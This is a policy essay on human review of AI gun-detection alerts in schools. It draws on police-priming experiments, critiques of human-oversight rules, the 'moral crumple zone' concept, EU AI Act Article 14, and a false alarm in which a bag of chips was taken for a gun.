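The standard doesn't appear to cover camera gun alerts in an occupied school. It addresses "unauthorized human activity", and Bold Group's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard Enhanced Action Pattern Setup* (2023), a manual for monitoring software, describes the standard as a process for burglar alarms. Level 4 would fit if a burglar alarm went off at night and video showed an intruder with a gun, but a student in a corridor at noon is authorized to be there. The Monitoring Association lists a separate standard, ATN-01, on how monitoring centers give notice of an "active threat detection". Judging by its title, ATN-01 is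 a closer match.

The burglar-alarm scale would also be awkward for the most common kind of gun alert, a picture of something that might be a weapon. Level 2 means that somebody is probably there, which is useful to know about a locked warehouse but not about an occupied school. Level 4 requires a confirmed threat to life. A reviewer who isn't sure about the bag of chips has no level in between that means "possible gun". A scale for gun alerts would need such a level, like IntelliSee's "unclear" label, and a rule about whom to notify when a reviewer chooses it.

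### What the reviewer of a gun image lacks

The most promising feature of burglar-alarm verification is its use of independent sources. The owner, the eyewitness and the camera don't depend on the motion detector, so they are unlikely to repeat its mistake. ShotSpotter's reviewers have less of this advantage because they listen to the same recordings that the software analyzed, though they have recordings of each sound from several microphones. A reviewer who gets a single still from a gun-detection camera has only the image that triggered the alert.

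Gun-detection vendors could narrow that gap without new equipment by checking another camera angle or phoning the school first. Both take time, and vendors compete on speed. ShotSpotter's average of 43 seconds is roughly ten times the three to five seconds that ZeroEyes has advertised, which gives reviewers time to replay a doubtful recording. But ShotSpotter's results are still poor or unknown, so extra time alone does not guarantee a good decision.

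No published ZeroEyes or Omnilert contract appears to fine the company for a false alarm that brings police to a school, and IntelliSee argued against such terms in Iowa. A school district could add a fine to its next contract, but it would also have to account for misses, because a vendor fined only for false alarms could avoid every fine by forwarding no alerts. New York made the opposite mistake with ShotSpotter by holding the company accountable for misses but not for false alarms.

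Gunshot sensors and burglar alarms are imperfect comparisons for AI gun detection. A business can often accept a late response to a burglary, but in a school shooting, people could die during a one-minute wait for confirmation. A gunshot alert usually sends officers to a location, while an image of a gun sends them after a particular person, whom they may handcuff if the reviewer is wrong. Cities chose neighborhoods for ShotSpotter because shootings were common there. Guns are much rarer in school corridors, so a larger share of the alerts an equally skilled reviewer confirmed would be false.

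Companies that detect guns on camera are easier to hold to account than those that sell gunshot sensors, because their alerts are easier to check. A gunshot may leave no trace, so SoundThinking can fairly say that a lack of evidence on the street doesn't prove an alert false. A camera alert comes with a picture, a time and a place, and the school can usually identify the student and inspect the object, such as a bag of chips or a clarinet. New York's police couldn't settle 82% of ShotSpotter alerts in a month, but a school should be able to settle most of its gun alerts by the end of the day. A vendor that collected the results could publish an actual false-alarm rate.

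## What a human-confirmed alert does to the police response and to responsibility

Human review could make some of the software's mistakes more dangerous, because an error gains credibility when a person approves it. This criticism combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who receive a confirmed alert trust it more than the system's record justifies. The second is that review shifts blame onto somebody without giving anyone more control over what happens.

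### What officers do when they expect a gun

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how officers react when a dispatcher wrongly reports a gun, in an experiment that involved no AI. According to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, about 300 serving officers with an average of 11 years on the job took part, from 18 agencies. Each stood in front of a blank simulator screen with a laser training pistol and heard the same recorded call about a possible trespass, in which a stranger was walking around a house and peering in the windows.

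About 100 officers heard nothing more. Half of the others also heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone. The screen then showed a man with his hands in his jacket pocket. About half the officers saw him quickly pull out a phone and point it at them as if to film, while the others saw him pull out a handgun and point it at them.

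| What the dispatcher said about the man | Officers who shot him when he pulled out a phone |
|---|---|
| nothing about an object | 28% |
| he appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| he appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |

Each row covers only about 50 officers, so the percentages are rough. The true rate is probably between 48% and 74% for officers who heard about a gun, and between 17% and 42% for those who heard nothing about an object. Even so, the false report clearly made the mistake more likely.

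All the officers who faced the handgun fired, whatever they had heard. A correct report of a gun therefore couldn't improve on the control group's result, although on a real call it might have led officers to take cover or keep their distance. Taylor also noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later at the man with the gun. He called this observation anecdotal, but it suggests that false reassurance can endanger an officer.

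Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from the University of Colorado Denver, he argues that officers don't always err on the side of their own safety, because if they did, far more than 6% of those who expected a phone would have fired.

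The percentages from Taylor's experiment don't apply to school alerts, because the man in it produced an object suddenly and the officers could not back off or call out to him. But the experiment does support Stanley's 2022 warning that error-prone gun detectors could lead to more tragic confrontations over phones and toys.

Taylor's experiment gives less support to the charge of laundering, because it didn't vary who had identified the gun. A direct test would tell some officers that software had flagged a possible gun, and others that a trained analyst had confirmed one. If the second group shot more men with phones, the difference would show the effect of human approval. Without that comparison, the experiment shows only the danger of false gun reports in general, including those from neighbors.

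Research on 911 centers also suggests that a dispatcher's label affects how officers see a call. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes a finding by Jessica Gillooly, who studies call-takers, that officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental health or public assault call as high priority if dispatch had already done so. Coding a call is different from deciding to shoot, but the officers chose the code after seeing the situation themselves.

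Some people in the dispatch business draw a more favorable lesson from research on prior information. In *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, Frayne and Clawson (2023) recommend a different study to dispatch instructors as proof that telling police about race and weapons in advance is valuable. This is compatible with Taylor's results, in which correct information about the phone cut errors from 28% to 6%. The value of advance information depends on how often it is right. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert's reviewers forwarded required the police.

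### What goes missing between the picture and the radio

An officer in a patrol car may receive only a sentence about the alert, without the picture or any indication of how confident the reviewer was in what it showed. At Kenwood, the report no longer included the principal's doubt about the object by the time the first officer arrived.

The officer may also not know who confirmed the gun or what that person saw. "Verified" could mean that one stranger looked at a still image for a second, or that three local people watched the video. Baltimore County's procedure makes this harder to judge, because being sent to a school implies that somebody has checked. Superintendent Myriam Rogers told CBS News that emergency personnel go to the location after someone verifies a credible threat. An officer who knew that rule could reasonably assume it had been followed at Kenwood, but the district's safety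 staff had canceled the alert.

County police later said the officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. That may be fair to the officers, who apparently hadn't heard about the cancellation, but it is a poor defense of the department, because one of its own officers had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it.

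At both Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, the people who corrected the mistake had looked at pictures. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a reviewer's approval is most misleading when the recipient can't check it. Even officers who have the picture may not look at it, as the students say happened at Kenwood.

The officers' alleged remarks after the search complicate the claim that they trusted the alert too much. According to The New Republic, one told the students that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts". If the officers knew before they arrived that the report came from Omnilert, they may have drawn their guns even though they doubted there was a weapon. Officers may prepare for a gun even when they think one is unlikely. In that case, the excessive response would come from fear of the rare real gun, and telling officers the system's error rate might change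 little.

David Riedman, who runs the K-12 School Shooting Database, puts more of the responsibility on how companies sell these systems. He told The Washington Post that they are unproven but "marketed as providing a lot of certainty and security". Riedman worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023, and both he and the company say his employment was terminated. His complaint fits the company's advice that customers should trust that every alert is a real threat. That advice may well affect how a principal reacts, but it is unclear whether responding officers ever hear it.

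### What a dispatcher could pass on

Gillooly (2020) concludes that training should help call-takers assess risk in more sophisticated ways, and that "preserving uncertainty" may improve police encounters. A gun-detection alert has more information to preserve than most 911 calls, because it starts with a picture and a reviewer's decision that could be recorded.

| What the review center knows | What the officer may hear | What the dispatcher could say or do |
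|---|---|---|
| how sure the reviewer was | "a person with a weapon" | "possible gun, picture unclear" |
| who looked, and at what | "verified" | "one remote reviewer, one still image, nobody at the school has confirmed it" |
| the picture | a description | look at the picture and send it to the officers |
| that someone canceled the alert | nothing | check the alert's status before and after sending a car |

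Checking the image need not delay the response, because a dispatcher can send a car first and look at the image while the car is on its way. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived two minutes after the alleged dispatch time, and the district's staff also needed two minutes to cancel the alert.

A cautious word from the dispatcher may do little once an officer has heard "gun". In Taylor's study, the dispatcher said only that the man "appeared" to be holding a gun, yet 62% of the officers shot him when he produced a phone. Naming a specific harmless possibility, such as a clarinet, might work better, since officers who expected a phone rarely shot at one. But if the object is actually a rifle, the officer may react too slowly. The dispatcher should therefore mention a harmless object only when somebody can see signs of one in the picture.

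Gillooly, as quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice, suggests defining more specifically the incident types that call-takers have to judge subjectively, and giving call-takers more feedback. A 911 center could create an incident type called "camera alert, possible gun", with its own instructions for officers. A fixed category would be easier to use under pressure than improvised wording. The center could then record what officers found each time and tell dispatchers the results, so that after a year or two they would know how often such alerts were right in their area.

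The instructions could give officers more time, which Taylor considers critical. An officer who can watch a student from behind cover has a chance to see the chip bag. That won't always be possible, as Taylor says. If other evidence points to an active shooting, such as a caller who has heard gunfire, people could die while officers wait to observe.

Cancellations need a different fix, because a notice sent to the alert's original recipients can't reach anyone who has only a screenshot. A vendor could print a number on every alert image and let 911 dispatchers use it to look up the alert's current status. A dispatcher who received a screenshot from any source could then see whether someone had canceled the alert.

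Baltimore County instead focused on teaching people the existing procedure. The steps that Baltimore County Public Schools announced a week after the incident don't include having dispatchers check whether an alert has been canceled, so dispatchers could still send an officer to a canceled alert if someone forgot the procedure.

### Whether a human check protects the people who sell the system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the claim about blame most fully. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of a check makes governments comfortable with algorithms they should have rejected.

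Green's examples include software that estimates whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime. The policies assume that judges can correct the software's mistakes by overriding it. He cites studies in which people made the results worse by overriding such advice. Explanations of how the software worked didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

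Green also describes how vendors and agencies can "have it both ways" by promoting an algorithm as better than people, then pointing to the people who check it when somebody questions its accuracy. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the software's vendors blamed the people who had used it. The city's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put the system in place.

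Some of this applies closely to gun detection. Vendors say that software watches cameras more steadily than guards do, but they rely on people to remove its mistakes. When mistakes get through, the companies can still call the process a success. Omnilert told CBS News that its part ended when the Kenwood alert was marked as resolved, and that the system had sent a possible threat to people for review. By that standard, a false alarm is part of normal operation, and the company is not responsible if people handle it badly afterward.

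Green's view of overrides fits gun detection less well. A gun reviewer has to say what is in a picture, which is usually easier than a judge's task of deciding whether a risk score is right about what a defendant might do months later. Vendors also deliberately set the software to flag too much in order to miss fewer guns, so frequent overrides don't show that it is too bad to use. But the policy problem Green identifies remains, since a school board may buy the system trusting a human check whose error rate it has never seen.

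Before making such a purchase, a public agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain approval after a public review under his proposal. A school district could meet that standard only if the vendor tested its reviewers and released the results. The requirement would also put responsibility for an untested system on the officials who bought it rather than on whoever received a bad alert.

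### Who became the crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this transfer of blame a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They made the wrong decision partly because the designers had given them the wrong information.

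She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with the sudden handover, that counts only as a human failure. Omnilert draws a similar boundary when it claims that its system "operated as designed" at Kenwood, because the company's account ends when it hands the alert to the district.

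The Kenwood principal fits Elish's description better than anyone else involved. She had no authority over the alert, and the way it appeared on her phone may have hidden the cancellation, much as a gauge misled the operators at Three Mile Island. The official explanations then centered on her call to the resource officer, and much of the district's response concerned training people to follow the rules.

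But she was not simply a scapegoat, because she had control over whom she called. She also wasn't the only one blamed. The students sued Omnilert as well, and headlines described an AI system that mistook chips for a gun.

The vendor's reviewer is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone. That person could have stopped the alert by dismissing it, but remains anonymous, and Omnilert defended the decision by saying the image still looks like a gun. Vendors' reviewers have more control over a flag than anyone else, so the claim that human review adds no control is wrong about them. It is more accurate about the people who later receive an approved picture and can't withdraw it.

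The principal's letter to parents at Lawton Chiles shifted some of the responsibility to the child by warning about pretending to have a weapon. Elish describes a similar shift in Google's early reports on its self-driving cars, which attributed nearly all accidents to human drivers. She suggests that the cars might have caused some of the many rear-end collisions by driving in ways other drivers didn't expect. In both cases, people outside the system took the blame for not behaving as its design assumed.

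Elish expects blame to fall on operators mainly when an accident attracts immediate attention, so she does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became widely known. If Elish is right, a prompt and independent account of a false alarm would help protect both the principal and the student from taking too much of the blame.

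### The case for sending the doubtful picture

A reviewer who dismisses most flags prevents false alarms. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged in Baltimore County. If people did all of that filtering, the district would have received about 25 times as many alerts without reviewers. Few principals would have kept checking them, and a real gun could easily have been missed among false alarms for objects such as umbrellas.

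Human review could reduce the total danger from false alarms even if approval makes each remaining one much more dangerous. If police would respond to every alert with or without approval, each remaining false alarm would have to become 25 times as dangerous to cancel out the 96% reduction. In Taylor's experiment, officers who were falsely told of a gun were about 2.2 times as likely to shoot the man with the phone as officers who were told nothing about an object. The added effect of human approval is probably smaller, since an unreviewed alert would mention a gun too.

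Two things weaken that argument. First, the software may have done much of the filtering itself. If reviewers dismissed only 60% of the flags they saw, the break-even factor would fall from 25 to 2.5. Second, police probably wouldn't respond to every unreviewed alert. In a hypothetical case, they would answer one in 50 of 10,000 raw flags, or 200. If review cut the flags to 400 but led police to answer them all, the number of responses would double. A filter can therefore remove most of the errors and still send more officers to harmless students.

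Vendors also have a serious case for forwarding an image when the reviewer isn't sure. Omnilert and ZeroEyes both consider a missed gun worse than a false alarm. Police already respond when a frightened caller thinks he has seen a gun, usually without a picture, and a trained reviewer's uncertain image gives them at least as much information. The reviewer doesn't order anyone to shoot, and an arriving officer can find out what the object is, as one did at Lawton Chiles, where nobody was hurt.

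The risks of that policy fall mostly on other people. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that false reports risk causing "alarm fatigue" and dangerous situations when armed police search a school for a shooter. A parent could accept those risks to catch a real attacker. But that reasoning only justifies sending the picture, not describing it as a confirmed gun. A vendor that forwards images on a small chance of a gun should tell the recipients that the chance is small.

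Green would question whether a system without reviewers is the right comparison. Schools probably wouldn't buy software that sent them 10,000 mostly wrong alerts a month, so the human check makes the product acceptable. If the real alternative is no gun-detection software, the value of the whole system depends on whether the guns it finds in time outweigh the false alarms that get past reviewers. In that case, the number of flags that reviewers dismiss doesn't show whether a school should have bought it.

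### How the review centers compare with the EU's rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, describes human oversight in more detail than the vendors' promises do, which makes it a useful standard for comparison. It covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It doesn't bind a US vendor selling to a US school, and even in Europe it is uncertain whether software that detects guns rather than faces would count as high-risk.

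The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a commercial summary, adds that overseers must be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

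| What an overseer needs | Vendor's reviewer | Customer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| to understand the system's limits | sees many wrong flags, but not the guns the software missed | Kenwood's principal reportedly had no Omnilert training |
| to remain aware of automation bias | no vendor appears to publish its training on this | no published training found in Baltimore County's account |
| to interpret the output | sees a marked image, and possibly a score | may receive an alert already described as verified |
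| to override the output | can dismiss a flag before anyone outside sees it | Baltimore County's safety staff can cancel an alert, but others already have the picture |

Vendors' reviewers do best on the power to override, since dismissing flags is their main task. The standard may be too weak on automation bias. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output. A vendor could therefore warn its reviewers about the bias, satisfy an inspector that they were aware of it, and still have reviewers who approve whatever the software flags.

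Article 14 has one advantage over a training course because it covers how the provider builds and supplies the system, including what reviewers see on their screens. Article 26(2) separately requires the organization using the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. At Kenwood, the district had given its safety staff the authority, but the principal had the picture.

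Neither provision specifies how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that regulators need clear standards for when oversight is effective. For gun detection, a simple standard could require reviewers to forward at least 95 of 100 planted guns and no more than a stated share of planted phones. Meeting it would give a review center evidence that its oversight worked, which a list of its reviewers' powers can't provide.

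### What carries over to other uses of AI

Companies that sell other kinds of AI also promise to keep a "human in the loop". Gun detection shows that the phrase conveys little unless the company says what the person can see and stop, and how often that person is wrong. It also shows that human review can end too early. In Green's courtroom examples, the judge who reads the software's advice also makes the decision, but a gun-alert reviewer makes a judgment that strangers act on, and they may never learn how uncertain it was. The same problem could arise wherever one person approves a machine's output and another relies on it, as when a remote contractor confirms a fraud warning and a bank then freezes the account.

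The error rates from gun detection don't carry over easily to other kinds of review, because they depend on how rare guns are among the flags. An equally skilled person checking invoices, where one in five has an error, could have a far better record. Few other reviewers make decisions where a miss may lead to deaths within seconds and a false alarm may bring armed police, so vendors have a better excuse than most companies for forwarding doubtful cases.

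Mistakes are also easier to discover in gun detection than in many other uses of AI, because the school can look in the student's bag. A court that uses AI to help decide whether to keep a defendant in jail may never know whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released.
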